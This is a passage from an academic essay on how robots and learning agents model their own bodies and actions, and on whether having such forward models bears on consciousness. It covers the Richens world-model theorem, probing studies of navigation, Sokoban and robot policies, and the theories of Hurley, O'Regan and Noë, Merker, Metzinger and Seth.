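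Suppose the map predicts that a six-legged robot will walk at 30 cm per second with one gait, and at 25 cm per second with another that puts little weight on the left front leg. That leg then breaks. The robot tries the first gait and walks at only 5 cm per second, so the program lowers its predictions for that gait and similar ones, but does not record in the map that a leg is broken. The robot then tries the second gait, reaches 22 cm per second and stops searching.

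A six-legged robot and an eight-jointed arm each compensated for many kinds of damage in under two minutes this way. They needed the map because a standard search through all the controller settings found none that worked. The robots therefore depended on a simulation of their undamaged bodies. An updated self-model has wider uses than the map, which only ranks behaviors by how well they should perform. For example, such a model could help a planner decide whether a robot with a bent leg will fit through a gap.

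Some animals may need even less of a body model. An octopus reaches for food by sending a bend along its arm until the suckers touch the target. Hoffmann suggests that it may not need to know the arm's length, and researchers have found no map of the body in its central nervous system.

### What makes a body model the agent's own

In an announcement by Columbia Engineering, Lipson called self-modelling "a primitive form of self-awareness", though he said the kind in Chen's study was "trivial compared to that of humans". But an accurate model of a robot's body is not necessarily a self-model. Suppose two arms of the same make, A and B, work side by side. A's computer holds two identical copies of a network, one to plan A's movements and one to predict where B will be. Only the first is A's self-model, because it receives A's commands and A's sensors show whether its predictions were right.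 If A's forearm gets bent out of shape, only that copy should change.

Manufacturers usually ship industrial robots with a body model already in the controller. This model takes in the robot's commands and guides its movements, but it stays wrong if a link bends. It still counts as a self-model, even though the robot did not learn it. Part of the human body model may also be innate, and Hoffmann takes as evidence for this that some people born without a limb still experience a phantom of it. The manufacturer's model is not corrected by the robot's own experience, but engineers can add such correction. The humanoid robot iCub starts with a model based on its design drawings, but it can touch one hand with the other in view of its cameras, then use any mismatch between the predicted positions to adjust the model.

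Whether a held tool counts as part of a robot's body depends on what the body model is for. After retraining, Chen's network treated the plastic stick as part of the arm, because the stick filled space and moved with the gripper. This is right for avoiding collisions, since the stick can hit things too, but it would be wrong for deciding what to repair. A Jacobian, which shows what moves with the motors, doesn't settle the question either, because it would include a firmly held stick and exclude the robot's own fixed base. People adapt to tools very quickly, but a robot that needed eight minutes of training whenever it picked up or put down a screwdriver would be of little use.

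It seems reasonable to say that an agent has a model of its own body if the model takes the agent's commands or posture as input, the agent uses it to control or perceive with that body, and the model can be corrected using errors from that body. The manufacturer's model meets only part of this definition because it is fixed. A robot could have such a model without experiencing anything, so the definition requires much less than the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's phenomenal self-model, which concerns the experience of being someone.

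In *The Sensation Modulating Network*, Nagarjuna and Karnam (2026) offer a speculative proposal about how bodies give rise to cognition. They object that engineers build robots' models, including Bongard's, from outside the agent, for example with an observer's camera or a program that searches through candidate models. They argue that an animal builds its model by acting and sensing in a frame anchored to its own body. Their objection to cameras applies more to the later robots than to Bongard's, whose tilt sensors were on its body. It also seems too strict, since people learn about their own faces from mirrors.

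A more serious limitation is that researchers often decide in advance what counts as the robot's body. Chen and colleagues cut everything outside a fixed boundary from the recordings, and Hu and colleagues picked out the arm by its color. People identify their own bodies without this help, and they can make mistakes. In the rubber hand illusion, an experimenter strokes a visible rubber hand and the person's hidden hand at the same time, and the person may come to feel that the rubber hand is theirs.

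A robot could use its commands to find its body, much as Nico used them to classify its reflection. Hoffmann describes efference copies as giving an agent privileged access to the state of its own body, since it has copies only of the commands that move that body. Li's method comes closest to using this access, because the network learns which regions of space respond to which motors. A nearby person's movements should average out during training, like those of the trolleys passing the robot's camera.

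## Forward models that form without being built in

Robots such as Chen's arm learned models of their bodies because researchers trained a network to predict the body. An agent trained only to act has no such network, but it may still have to learn what its actions do in order to act well. A forward model could then form inside the policy without being built in. Researchers would have to infer it from the agent's choices or find it in the policy network's activations, the numbers its units produce as it runs.

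According to a recent theorem, agents that are good at enough different tasks need internal models. This contradicts the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that intelligent behavior does not need such models, because an agent that keeps sensing and acting can use the world as "its own best model".

### Recovering a model from choices

The theorem in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) assumes an environment with a finite number of states, where the agent can get from any state to any other and the transition probabilities never change. The agent sees the whole state and follows a fixed rule that turns its history and current goal into an action. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then starting the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest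 sequence.

The theorem also assumes that the agent is competent, meaning that for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1 and a perfect agent would succeed 80% of the time, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

The proof recovers the transition probabilities by giving the agent carefully chosen goals. Suppose a push opens a sticky door 70% of the time, and a spring then closes it. We want to find this figure from a robot's choices alone, so we give the robot a goal it can meet in two ways. It can press a green button and then have the door open on at most r of its next ten pushes, or press a red button and then have the door open on more than r of them. The robot cannot affect how many pushes work, so it should press the button for the more likely outcome.

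| r | Chance of at most r openings | Chance of more than r openings | Best button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Red |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Red |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Green |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Green |

The best choice switches from red to green at r = 7, which happens only if the probability of opening is between about 0.65 and 0.74. Using more pushes narrows this range. The robot does not have to make any of the pushes, because its first action reveals its choice. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state gives a complete transition model.

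A less competent robot may switch in the wrong place, but not far from the right one. If δ is 0.4, it could still press red at r = 7, because a 38% chance is just above 0.6 × 62%. At r = 8 it would have to press green. In general, if P is the true probability and P̂ the recovered one, the error satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

With P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.1 for goals of depth 50 and 0.01 for goals of depth 5,000. The bound is weak for rare events. For an event with a probability of 0.001, the error at depth 50 could be nearly 0.007, so the agent might not have learned that the event can happen at all.

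Richens and colleagues tested a version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to these agents. The average error of the recovered model was still low, and it shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle goals of greater depth n.

The result does not extend to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. To open the door in one step, a robot needs to know that pushing works more often than pulling, but not how often either works. Richens and colleagues prove that the size of any transition probability cannot be inferred from the choices of even a perfect agent of this kind.

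*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, provided δ is below 0.5, and to agents that cannot see the whole state. The procedure works even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the procedure defines the goals in terms of the true states. Such an agent picks the likelier option and then moves at random, and it may achieve the goal without ever finding out.

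Cifuentes points out that an agent can be perfect without knowing the underlying transitions if its goals concern only what it observes. Moving at random is also optimal here only because the agent has unlimited time, and the result might not hold if slowness were penalized. A robot usually has limited time and has to judge its success from its sensors, so the extension supports claims about robots less than its title suggests.

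### What the recovered model shows

If a huge table listed the best action for every history and goal, the procedure would recover a transition model from it as easily as from a neural network. No entry in the table gives the next state for a given state and action, so the procedure derives the transitions by combining the results of many separate queries.

The theorem therefore shows that the policy contains the information in a forward model, but not that the agent has a component that makes predictions. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their proof doesn't show what the agent uses the model for, such as planning. The result is still much stronger than the good regulator theorem, since a rule that always gives the same response could satisfy that theorem.

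No real agent could store such a table, and a compact forward model would give the same competence using less memory. A very general agent would therefore plausibly have one, but this argument depends on memory limits that are not part of the theorem. The procedure can also miss a model that exists. If an agent predicts well but plans badly, its choices will not reflect what it has learned.

### Three grades of evidence

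Researchers who can examine a network's activations can look for more direct evidence. The easiest method is decoding, in which they train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to predict a fact from the activations, such as whether a robot has just hit a wall. If the probe works on new data, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. A more powerful probe may also compute the fact from other information in the activations.

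An intervention is stronger evidence. Researchers alter the activations that carry the information and check whether the agent behaves as if that information were different. If it does, the information affects behavior, but it could be serving as a memory or a goal rather than a prediction.

The most specific evidence for a forward model in perception would be an agent that compares its predicted input with the real input and responds to the difference. The electric fish do this when they cancel the effects of their own pulses. An agent could use a forward model only for planning and never compare its predictions with its senses, so a lack of comparison would not prove that it had no forward model.

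### Maps in the memory of blind agents

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) used reinforcement learning to train agents to reach a given point in simulated copies of real houses. At each step, an agent could move forward 25 cm, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop. It sensed only its own position and heading, and its recurrent network had no built-in map. In unfamiliar houses, the agents reached the goal 95.1% of the time, mostly by following walls. Agents without memory almost never reached it, and performance improved with longer memory, up to about 1,000 steps.

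A separate network learned to draw a floor plan from a blind agent's memory. The plans scored 32.5% on a measure of overlap with the real layout, compared with 12.5% when the memory came from an untrained agent. A second blind agent, trained to start with such memories, received the first agent's final memory and was given the same start and destination. It took shortcuts, some through places the first agent had never visited. It scored 85.0% on a measure that combines success with the directness of the route, about 13 points more than second agents that started with an empty memory.

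The second agent had practised using these memories, so its shortcuts do not show that the first agent used its memory as a map. A map is also not a forward model, because it records where the walls are but takes no action as input. The researchers found no conclusive evidence of such maps in agents with a depth camera, which suggests a map forms only when the agent has no easier way to do the task.

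The agents' collision detection is closer to a forward model. They had no touch sensor, but a linear probe of their memory could detect with 98% accuracy whether the last action had caused a collision. Just ten of the memory's 3,072 numbers were enough for 96%. Wijmans and colleagues suggest that an agent could infer a collision when it tries to move forward and its position changes in an unusual way. This would mean comparing expected and actual movement, but they did not test whether the network does this. It could instead have learned a fixed rule that a forward command followed by little movement means a wall.

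### Plans in a box-pushing game

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examined a model-free agent that plays Sokoban well. The agent's recurrent network runs three rounds of computation before each move and has a set of activations for each square of the board.

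The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The probes did far better with the network's activations than with the raw board, so the network had probably already made these predictions. Drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the network sometimes changed a route when its first version was blocked. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps before moving, its plans became more accurate.

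The researchers then altered the agent's plans. In 200 levels, the agent could take a short or a long route to the boxes, and in another 200 it could push one box along a short or a long route. It normally chose the short route. The researchers added the probes' directions to its activations to try to make it take the long route and still solve the level. As a control, they added random directions of similar size.

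| Layer altered | Agent's route: probe | Agent's route: random | Box's route: probe | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random changes sometimes worked too, and their success varied widely, so some of the effect may come from simply disturbing the network. The gap is still large enough to show that the plans guide the agent's behavior.

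These plans include the effects of the agent's actions on the boxes, which is much of what a forward model predicts. However, they cover only the actions the agent currently plans to take, and a forward model must also predict the result of a push the agent is not planning to make. The network probably works out such results when it rejects a blocked route, but Bush and colleagues did not isolate the part that does this. The study also contains no evidence that the agent compares its predictions with what happens. The agent changed its plans when walls appeared or disappeared during a game, but it could have done so by planning again from the new board.

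### An inverse model and a rat's brain

Similarity to a brain is another possible source of evidence. In *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours* (2024), Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues trained networks to make a simulated rat's body imitate the recorded movements of real rats. This approach followed an earlier virtual rodent by Merel and colleagues. The networks' activity predicted neural activity in the rats' motor cortex and striatum better than any measured feature of the rats' movements did.

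These networks took in the state of the body and the movement to reproduce, and returned the commands that would produce it. They were therefore inverse models by design, and the match suggests that the two brain areas do something similar. An inverse model contains information about what commands do; the cart's, for example, includes the same gain as its forward model. But getting a prediction from it requires rearranging the formula, and the comparison with the rats doesn't show that either the networks or the brains do this.

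### A language model in control of a robot

*Embodied GPT-5.1*, by Spinelli and Martins (2026) of the University of São Paulo, describes an experiment in which a language model that OpenAI released in 2025 steered a small two-wheeled robot. At each step, the model received a camera image, all the earlier images and its own earlier explanations. It then wrote a short explanation, followed by a command to advance, reverse or turn. It found and touched a toy penguin in four of five trials and got stuck against a table leg in the other. When the task was to knock the penguin over, it succeeded in two of five trials.

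In one trial the toy penguin was slightly to the left when the model sent the robot 60 cm forward, which took the penguin out of view. The model wrote that the penguin must now be off to the left and turned the robot 25 degrees that way. This is a correct inference about the effect of a movement. Spinelli and Martins consider such behavior consistent with a world model and note that the model had no training with a body. But they did not examine its activations, either by decoding or by intervention. The written explanations may not describe the computation that produced the command, and the model could have learned from text alone that things on the left stay on the left as one passes them.

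A later moment in the same trial is evidence against the model comparing new images with its expectations. The model wrote that the penguin was just to the left or slightly behind, and turned the robot 8 degrees, which was too little to bring the penguin back into view. The next image showed a different penguin in the distance, to the right. The model treated it as the target and drove towards it, without mentioning that this contradicted what it had just written. It may have switched targets on purpose, or it may not have checked the image against its expectation.

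In the other task, the model backed the robot away after hitting the penguin, saw that the toy was still standing and hit it again. This required comparing the outcome with the goal, as a thermostat does, but did not require comparing it with a prediction. A more informative experiment would ask the model to predict the view after several different commands from the same position. Researchers could then reverse the steering without telling the model and see whether its predictions changed with experience.

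### Information that a robot does not act on

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, show how misleading decoding can be. They tested robot policies of two kinds: the vision-language-action models π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and the video-based policies Fast-WAM and LingBot-VA. They kept the scenes familiar but changed the instruction to name a different object that was visible and within reach.

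| Setting | Policy | Went for the named object | Went for the usual object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | π0.5 | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| Simulation | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| Simulation | Fast-WAM | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| Simulation | LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 96.3% |
| Real robot | π0.5 | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 94.2% |

Linear probes on the two vision-language-action models nevertheless identified the newly named object almost perfectly, but this information rarely determined which object the robot picked up. The policies did use language to some extent. On one set of simulated tasks, replacing the instruction with a random sentence cut π0.5's success rate from 98.0% to 11.7%.

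Jiang and colleagues point out that many robot datasets pair each scene with a single task, so a policy can learn what to do from the scene alone. The theorem of Richens and colleagues doesn't apply to such a policy, even if it succeeds at many tasks, each in its own scene, because the theorem's procedure requires an agent whose choices change when its goal does.

The probes in this study decoded an instruction, not a predicted sensation, so the results don't show whether the policies contain forward models. But a network could accurately predict what it is about to see and ignore the prediction in the same way. Bell's experiments on paralysed fish suggest a way to test whether an agent makes and uses such predictions. Researchers could let the agent issue a command, block the command's usual effect on its sensors, and look for activity that reflects the missing input. They could then remove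 that activity and check whether the agent becomes worse at telling its own movements from outside events.

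## What theories of consciousness ask of an embodied agent

The ability to tell one's own movements from outside events also has a role in several theories of consciousness. These theories concern phenomenal consciousness. A system is conscious in this sense if there is something it is like to be it. Seeing a red light and feeling an itch are conscious experiences, but the brain's control of hormone release is not. Five positions give the body or its actions a central role, though not all of them require a forward model.

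### Hurley on perspective

In *Consciousness in Action* (1998), the philosopher Susan Hurley argued that only something that can act can perceive consciously. In her view, a conscious perceiver has a perspective on the world, which means partly that what it perceives depends on what it does, and partly that it is "keeping track" of this dependence, though not necessarily using concepts.

*Hurley's Transcendental Enactivism* traces Hurley's argument to Kant, who held that a perception counts as mine only if I can think about it. Hurley considered this too demanding, because many animals seem to have a unified perspective without being able to classify or judge. She also saw a regress. If one mental state represents a pencil and another represents something red, a third state representing that both belong to the same perspective would not unite them, because it would need uniting with them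 too. Hurley instead required the ability to use what one perceives in forming an intention, as when someone sees a cake on the table and decides to eat it.

People with blindsight report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, but if an experimenter makes them guess, they can often tell what shape or color is there. They don't use this information unprompted, so on Hurley's view it is not part of their perspective, even though their visual system has it.

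In 2008, Hurley described a control mechanism with five layers. The first is simple feedback, as in a thermostat. The second is a forward model, which uses copies of the system's outputs to predict its inputs. The third runs the same associations backwards, so that seeing an action can evoke the command for it, and the fourth can hold that command back. The fifth simulates inputs that are not present, which lets the system try out possibilities before acting. But Hurley warned against inferring the features of experience directly from those of the mechanism behind it. On her account, a forward model helps explain how an animal keeps track of what its actions do, but it does not follow that everything with a forward model has a perspective.

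### Seeing as a skill

O'Regan and Noë (2001), in *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*, hold that seeing is a way of exploring the world. Every sense has its own rules for how input changes with movement, which they call sensorimotor contingencies. Walking forward makes the image on the retina expand, and a blink makes it go blank. A blink does nothing to a sound, but turning the head changes the delay between the sound reaching one ear and the other. They argue that seeing differs from hearing because of these rules, and that different nerves or brain areas would not explain the difference.

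One of their examples, from the neuroscientist Donald MacKay, is a hand resting on a bottle. The skin soon adapts and sends few signals, but the person still feels a bottle. The brain is attuned to what would happen if the hand slid up to the narrow neck or down to the paper label. This knowledge is practical. Nobody can list every way a curved surface's appearance changes as the eyes move over it, but people notice something is wrong when they put on new glasses.

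A working missile guidance system also has mastery of how the target's image shifts when the missile turns. O'Regan and Noë therefore add a condition for visual awareness: the perceiver must be currently exercising this mastery and using it in thought and planning. A driver deep in conversation may brake and steer correctly without being aware that the car ahead is red. She becomes aware of the color when she thinks about it or mentions it to her passenger. O'Regan and Noë state that the same condition would apply to a machine, so they do not require the perceiver to be alive.

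In *Action in Perception* (2004), Noë used the theory to explain why a tomato looks like a solid object when only its front is visible. He argued that the perceiver has practical knowledge of how moving around the tomato would bring its back into view.

### A stable world for a moving animal

A walking animal's eyes sit in a turning head on a moving body, so its raw visual input changes constantly. In *The liabilities of mobility* (2005), the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker wrote that the animal is conscious of a stable world but not of the processing that removes the effects of its own motion. From this he inferred that consciousness arose to solve a decision-making problem in mobile animals with centralised brains.

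Merker (2007), in *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex*, places the key mechanism of consciousness in the upper brainstem. An animal has to decide together what to approach or avoid, how to move and which of its needs comes first. A thirsty deer that hears a wolf near the water cannot decide these separately. Butlin and colleagues describe the result as one model of the agent in its environment, weighted by its current needs. The superior colliculus, a midbrain region, combines the spatial senses with balance to represent the body's position and movement, and other regions supply information about the body's physiological state.

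Some of the evidence comes from epilepsy surgery in the mid-twentieth century, when Wilder Penfield and Herbert Jasper removed large areas of cortex from patients under local anaesthetic. The patients stayed conscious and kept talking. Merker also argues, based on their behavior, that children born without a cortex are conscious. Neither finding is decisive, because the surgical patients kept much of their cortex and the children cannot report what they experience. Adults who lose most of the cortex on both sides typically enter a vegetative state. Merker says this may be because the loss disrupts brainstem mechanisms that normally receive input from the cortex. The philosopher Jonathan Birch has criticised the evidence for the theory.

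### Metzinger and Seth on the self

In *Being No One* (2003), Thomas Metzinger argued that the brain makes a model of the whole organism, and that nobody has a self in the sense of an inner thing. In his account, an experience of being someone arises when this self-model is "transparent", meaning that the system cannot recognise it as a model, much as a person looking through a clean window does not see the glass. The self-model must also be part of a single model that represents the world as present now.

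Metzinger later cited the four-legged robot built by Bongard and his colleagues as a system that represents its own body without being conscious. On his view, then, learning a good body model is not enough for consciousness, even when the robot uses the model to walk. In 2009 he and the neuroscientist Olaf Blanke argued that the simplest kind of conscious selfhood requires identification with a body, a sense of where one is and a basic perspective, but not the experience of agency. Hurley's regress would be a problem for any theory on which a self-model unites experiences merely by representing them as one person's. Metzinger can reply that experiences are united by how the self-model fits into the rest of the system, not by an extra representation that they belong together.

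In *Being You* (2021), the neuroscientist Anil Seth argued that the brain predicts signals from inside the body, such as those from the heart and blood vessels, and that emotions and the most basic feeling of being a self are perceptions built from these predictions. The predictions help keep the body alive. For example, blood pressure tends to fall when a person stands up, and the brain can tighten the vessels before the fall becomes dangerous. This regulation resembles control with a forward model, except that the predicted state is internal and the commands go to organs as well as limbs. Seth connects consciousness with life and doubts that computation alone is enough for consciousness.

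Pae (2026), in *Body-Grounded Perspective Formation and Conative Attunement in Artificial Agents*, built a small simulated agent with a network that learned to predict how each movement would change the agent's internal state. The agent moved around a 15-by-15 grid and received a view of nearby squares, an efference copy, and a signal of "bodily viability" that tended to rise near the top of the grid and fall near the bottom. When Pae trained the policy to follow the network's predictions, the agents spent a median of 69.0% of their time in the most favorable ninth of the grid. Without that training they spent 38.4% of their time there, although they also predicted the changes well. An agent can therefore predict how its movements will affect its body but make little use of those predictions when it acts. Pae also argues that sensing one's body from within is a matter of information and doesn't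 presuppose biology. The experiment doesn't test this claim, which Seth would probably reject.

The five positions differ in what they require.

| Position | Forward model | Practical skill | Body | Life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurley | Yes, as one layer of the mechanism proposed in 2008 | Yes, in intentional action | Yes | Not as such |
| O’Regan and Noë | Not as a separate component | Yes | Some means of sensing and moving | No |
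| Merker | A body-and-world model that allows for self-motion | Only as part of choosing actions | A mobile one | Unclear, though bodily needs are part of the model |
| Metzinger | Not necessarily | No | A model of one | No |
| Seth | Yes, for the body's internal state | No | One with an internal state to regulate | Probably |

### The argument behind AE-2

The indicator AE-2 requires a system to model how its outputs affect its inputs and to use that model in perception or control. Butlin and colleagues draw mainly on Hurley, the sensorimotor theory and the midbrain theory to support it, and their argument has three premises.

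1. A conscious system has a single point of view on its surroundings.
2. To have a point of view, a system must distinguish sensory changes caused by its own movement from changes with other causes.
3. To make this distinction, it needs a model of how its outputs affect its inputs.

If all three are true, every conscious system has a model of this kind and uses it in perception.

Hurley's imagined case of a patient whose brain halves have been surgically separated, so that each controls one hand, helps to explain the first premise. Asked what he sees, the patient signals with his right hand that there is just one light and it is wholly red, and with his left hand that there is just one light and it is wholly green. We cannot attribute both experiences to one consciousness, because they do not fit together in a single perspective. The second premise comes from the situation of any moving agent.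 If the agent can tell the effects of its own movement from other changes, it implicitly separates a self, located in a moving body, from the place the body moves through. The third premise extends the reafference principle to any such agent.

Research on animals gives the argument some independent support. Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka, who study the evolution of learning, propose hallmarks of consciousness that include the ability to distinguish self from other and to represent the moving body in space.

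Butlin and colleagues write that consciousness "arguably" requires a single point of view, and they do not endorse the claim that AE-2 is necessary for it. They claim only that systems with more of their indicators are better candidates for consciousness.

The wording of AE-2 also differs from the argument's conclusion. The phrase "including some systematic effects" is meant to distinguish embodiment from agency in general. When someone turns their head, the view shifts in a regular way, whereas each new position that AlphaGo received could also depend on its opponent's move. AE-2 includes "or control" because bodies with many joints need continuous, precise adjustment, for which forward models are especially useful. But the argument about a point of view supports only the use of the model in perception. A robot that used a forward model to guide its gripper, but never sorted the changes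 in its input by cause, would meet AE-2, and the three premises would give us no reason to credit it with a point of view. The midbrain theory offers some support for including control, since the model it describes is used to select actions.

### Why the wording mentions only internal processes

Butlin and colleagues adopt the working hypothesis of computational functionalism, the view that carrying out the right kind of computations is necessary and sufficient for consciousness. This hypothesis limits how they can define embodiment.

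Suppose a robot turns its camera around a room, and every turn shifts the image. A second robot runs the same program with its camera disconnected, but by coincidence, electrical noise gives its processor exactly the images the first robot receives. The second robot's outputs don't affect its inputs, but both robots carry out the same computations, so according to computational functionalism, either both are conscious or neither is. An indicator that required outputs to have actual effects on inputs would treat them differently.

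AE-2 therefore has a "narrow" wording, which refers only to what happens inside the system. A system counts as embodied if it has learned and uses a model of how its outputs affect its inputs, even if the model is false. The second robot would qualify, although it misrepresents itself as moving a camera. So could a program that controls a simulated body in a simulated world, where its outputs have regular effects on its inputs but no physical limb moves.

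The same difficulty arises for self-maintenance, the activity by which living things keep themselves going. A system might act to keep an internal "energy measure" from falling even though an operator supplies its power regardless of what it does. Butlin and colleagues could have written a narrow indicator for this too, but decided that doing so would go against the spirit of the theories that emphasise self-maintenance.

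One could say much the same about AE-2. Hurley's account of perspective holds that perception depends on action and that the perceiver keeps track of this dependence. The narrow wording keeps only the second claim. It loses more of O'Regan and Noë's account, because they identify seeing with exploring, and the second robot explores nothing. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) sorts theories of consciousness by the level of description each treats as critical, such as the computation, the organism, or the organism together with its environment. In those terms, AE-2 turns claims about the organism and its environment into a claim about computation. Someone who accepts the original claims can therefore agree that a system meets AE-2 but deny that it has the embodiment those claims describe.

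### Doubts about the second and third premises

"Point of view" can mean several things. A fixed security camera has one in the geometric sense, since it records the scene from a particular place, but it doesn't distinguish itself from the scene. In a richer sense, having a point of view includes some grasp of that distinction. The second premise is plausible only in the richer sense. The first is most plausible in a thinner sense, in which every experience is an experience for someone. The argument works only if the first premise also holds in the richer sense, which is harder to establish.

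Merker quotes a "scale of sentience" from Indian tradition that starts with a bare "This" and ends with awareness of oneself as the one affected, and he counts every stage as conscious. A vague feeling of warmth might belong to the first stage, and its content doesn't seem to distinguish self-caused from external change. His theory suggests the reply that this distinction belongs to the mechanism that makes experience possible and need not appear in every experience. But that is an empirical claim about how brains evolved, and the three premises alone do not support it.

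The third premise is too strong. A robot with a gyroscope can tell whether its camera or the scene moved without consulting its commands, and the singing cricket seems to manage with a gate instead of a prediction. An agent needs something closer to a forward model to detect a push while it is turning, because it must know how far its command should have turned it. The premise therefore holds for agents that must precisely separate the effects of their own actions from outside effects while moving. A cruder distinction requires less, and Hurley's account does not specify how precise a conscious perceiver has to be.

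### Dreams and paralysis

Dreams would be hard to explain if experience depended on moving and sensing the results. During REM sleep, when dreams are most vivid, the brainstem stops most motor commands from reaching the muscles. A person may dream of running down a street while lying still, with very little sensory input. O'Regan and Noë note that blinking has no effect in a dream, and suggest that this gives people the impression that something unusual is happening. Most dreamers have no such impression, even when the scene changes in ways that would be impossible in waking life.

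Dreams fit better with theories that require an internal model. If Grush is right that the brain produces imagery by running a forward model cut off from the senses, it might produce dreams in the same way. AE-2 can also accommodate a dreamer if it requires only that the system be able to use the model in perception or control, not that it always be doing so.

Waking paralysis is a clearer test, because people can describe it afterwards. In 1947 the anaesthetist Scott Smith had colleagues paralyse him completely with the drug curare while a machine kept him breathing. He remained conscious and later reported what had happened around him, so conscious experience does not require the ability to move at the time. Noë replies that perceivers need the relevant sensorimotor skills but need not be moving. This is reasonable, but it fits the earlier requirement that mastery "be exercised now" only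 if exercising it includes something like being ready for the changes that movement would bring, as with the hand resting on the bottle.

Eye paralysis also provides evidence that efference copies play a role. Hurley cites the case of a person who tries to turn a paralysed eye and sees the world move, although the image on the retina stays where it was. The same input produces a different experience, which makes sense if the brain predicted a shift that did not occur. This shows that a prediction can affect what someone experiences, but not that experience requires a prediction.

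A being that had never been able to act and had never learned what actions do would be the decisive test case. In *Mental Reality* (1994), the philosopher Galen Strawson imagined such beings, the "Weather Watchers", which are rooted to the ground and incapable of any behavior but have sensations and a great interest in the weather. Most people can make sense of the story, so agency seems not to be part of what "conscious" means. This counts against Hurley, who held that a perceiver without agency is unintelligible. It is weaker evidence against AE-2 as an indicator, because a being we can conceive of may never exist. Tim Bayne, Seth and Marcello Massimini suggested in 2020 that real cases might exist, for example in a brain hemisphere that surgeons have disconnected from the rest of the brain but left in place with its blood supply. Such a hemisphere could not report any experience, however,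 and even if it were conscious, it might retain a model learned before the operation.

In a commentary published with the 2001 article, Veijo Virsu and Simo Vanni raised a similar doubt. They pointed to pain, phantom limbs and the zigzag patterns that some people see during a migraine, none of which seems to involve exploring anything. People also enjoy music without moving their ears.

### Corrections that nobody notices

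The body uses much of its sensory feedback without awareness. Pierre Fourneret and Marc Jeannerod demonstrated this in 1998 by asking people to draw a line to a target with their hand hidden. They saw only the line, on a screen, and on some trials a computer tilted the line by up to 10 degrees. People corrected for the tilt and hit the target, so their hands must have veered the other way. But when asked which way their hand had gone, they mostly answered close to straight ahead.

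Fourneret and Jeannerod's participants could watch the line drift and correct it, so the result does not prove that they used a forward model. It does show that a mismatch between what people do and what they see can guide the hand without their experiencing the mismatch. That finding agrees with *The liabilities of mobility*, which holds that such processing stays outside consciousness.

In *Visual Experience and Motor Action* (2001), the philosopher Andy Clark argued that conscious vision helps a person choose what to act on and what kind of action to take, while other processes control the details of the movement. Some of his evidence came from D.F., a patient whose brain had been damaged by carbon monoxide. She could not report the angle of a slot, but she turned a card to the correct angle when posting it through. Researchers still dispute how far her control of action was separate from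 her perception.

This is a problem for anyone who thinks that visual experience consists in controlling movement. It is only a small problem for Hurley, because her condition concerns the use of perception in forming intentions, which is close to the role Clark gives it. O'Regan and Noë can accept it too, since the distracted driver in their example steers without being aware of what she is responding to.

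A defender of AE-2 can add that a capacity may be a background condition for consciousness even if it doesn't distinguish conscious states from unconscious ones. For example, nobody stays conscious for long without blood flow to the brain, but blood also reaches regions whose work is wholly unconscious. A forward model might be part of what gives an animal a point of view, even if most of the model's predictions never enter the animal's experience. This answers Fourneret and Jeannerod's finding and Clark's, because both compare conscious with unconscious processing in people who have forward models in either case.

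The reply makes the claim harder to test, because such comparisons can no longer count against it. The remaining test is to look at people or animals that lack the model, starting with those that lack a cerebellum, the likely site of the forward model for movement. In 2014 Feng Yu and colleagues described a 24-year-old woman who had been born without one. She walked unsteadily and slurred her speech, but she was clearly conscious. If the cerebellum were the only place where the brain predicts the effects of its actions, AE-2 could not be necessary for consciousness. A defender of the claim has to say that other regions also make such predictions, perhaps including the midbrain structures that Merker describes. This is plausible for the effects of eye and head movements on vision, but it needs separate evidence.

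### Know-how without a stored model

Butlin and colleagues take the sensorimotor theory to imply that consciousness requires learning a model of how outputs affect inputs. Many who hold such views would object, including enactivists, who regard perception as skilled activity in the world and deny that the skill consists in storing and consulting a description. For example, a cyclist can stay upright without anything in her head predicting the angle of the bicycle.

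Rafiee and Richard Sutton, the designer of the model-based agent Dyna, bring this position to machine learning in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They argue that no internal model can capture the richness of the world, so an agent has to keep interacting with it. Their example of skill without a model is Pengi, a 1987 program that linked perception directly to action. But they count world models among the methods that capture part of the connection between action and perception, because such models predict how input changes when the agent acts.

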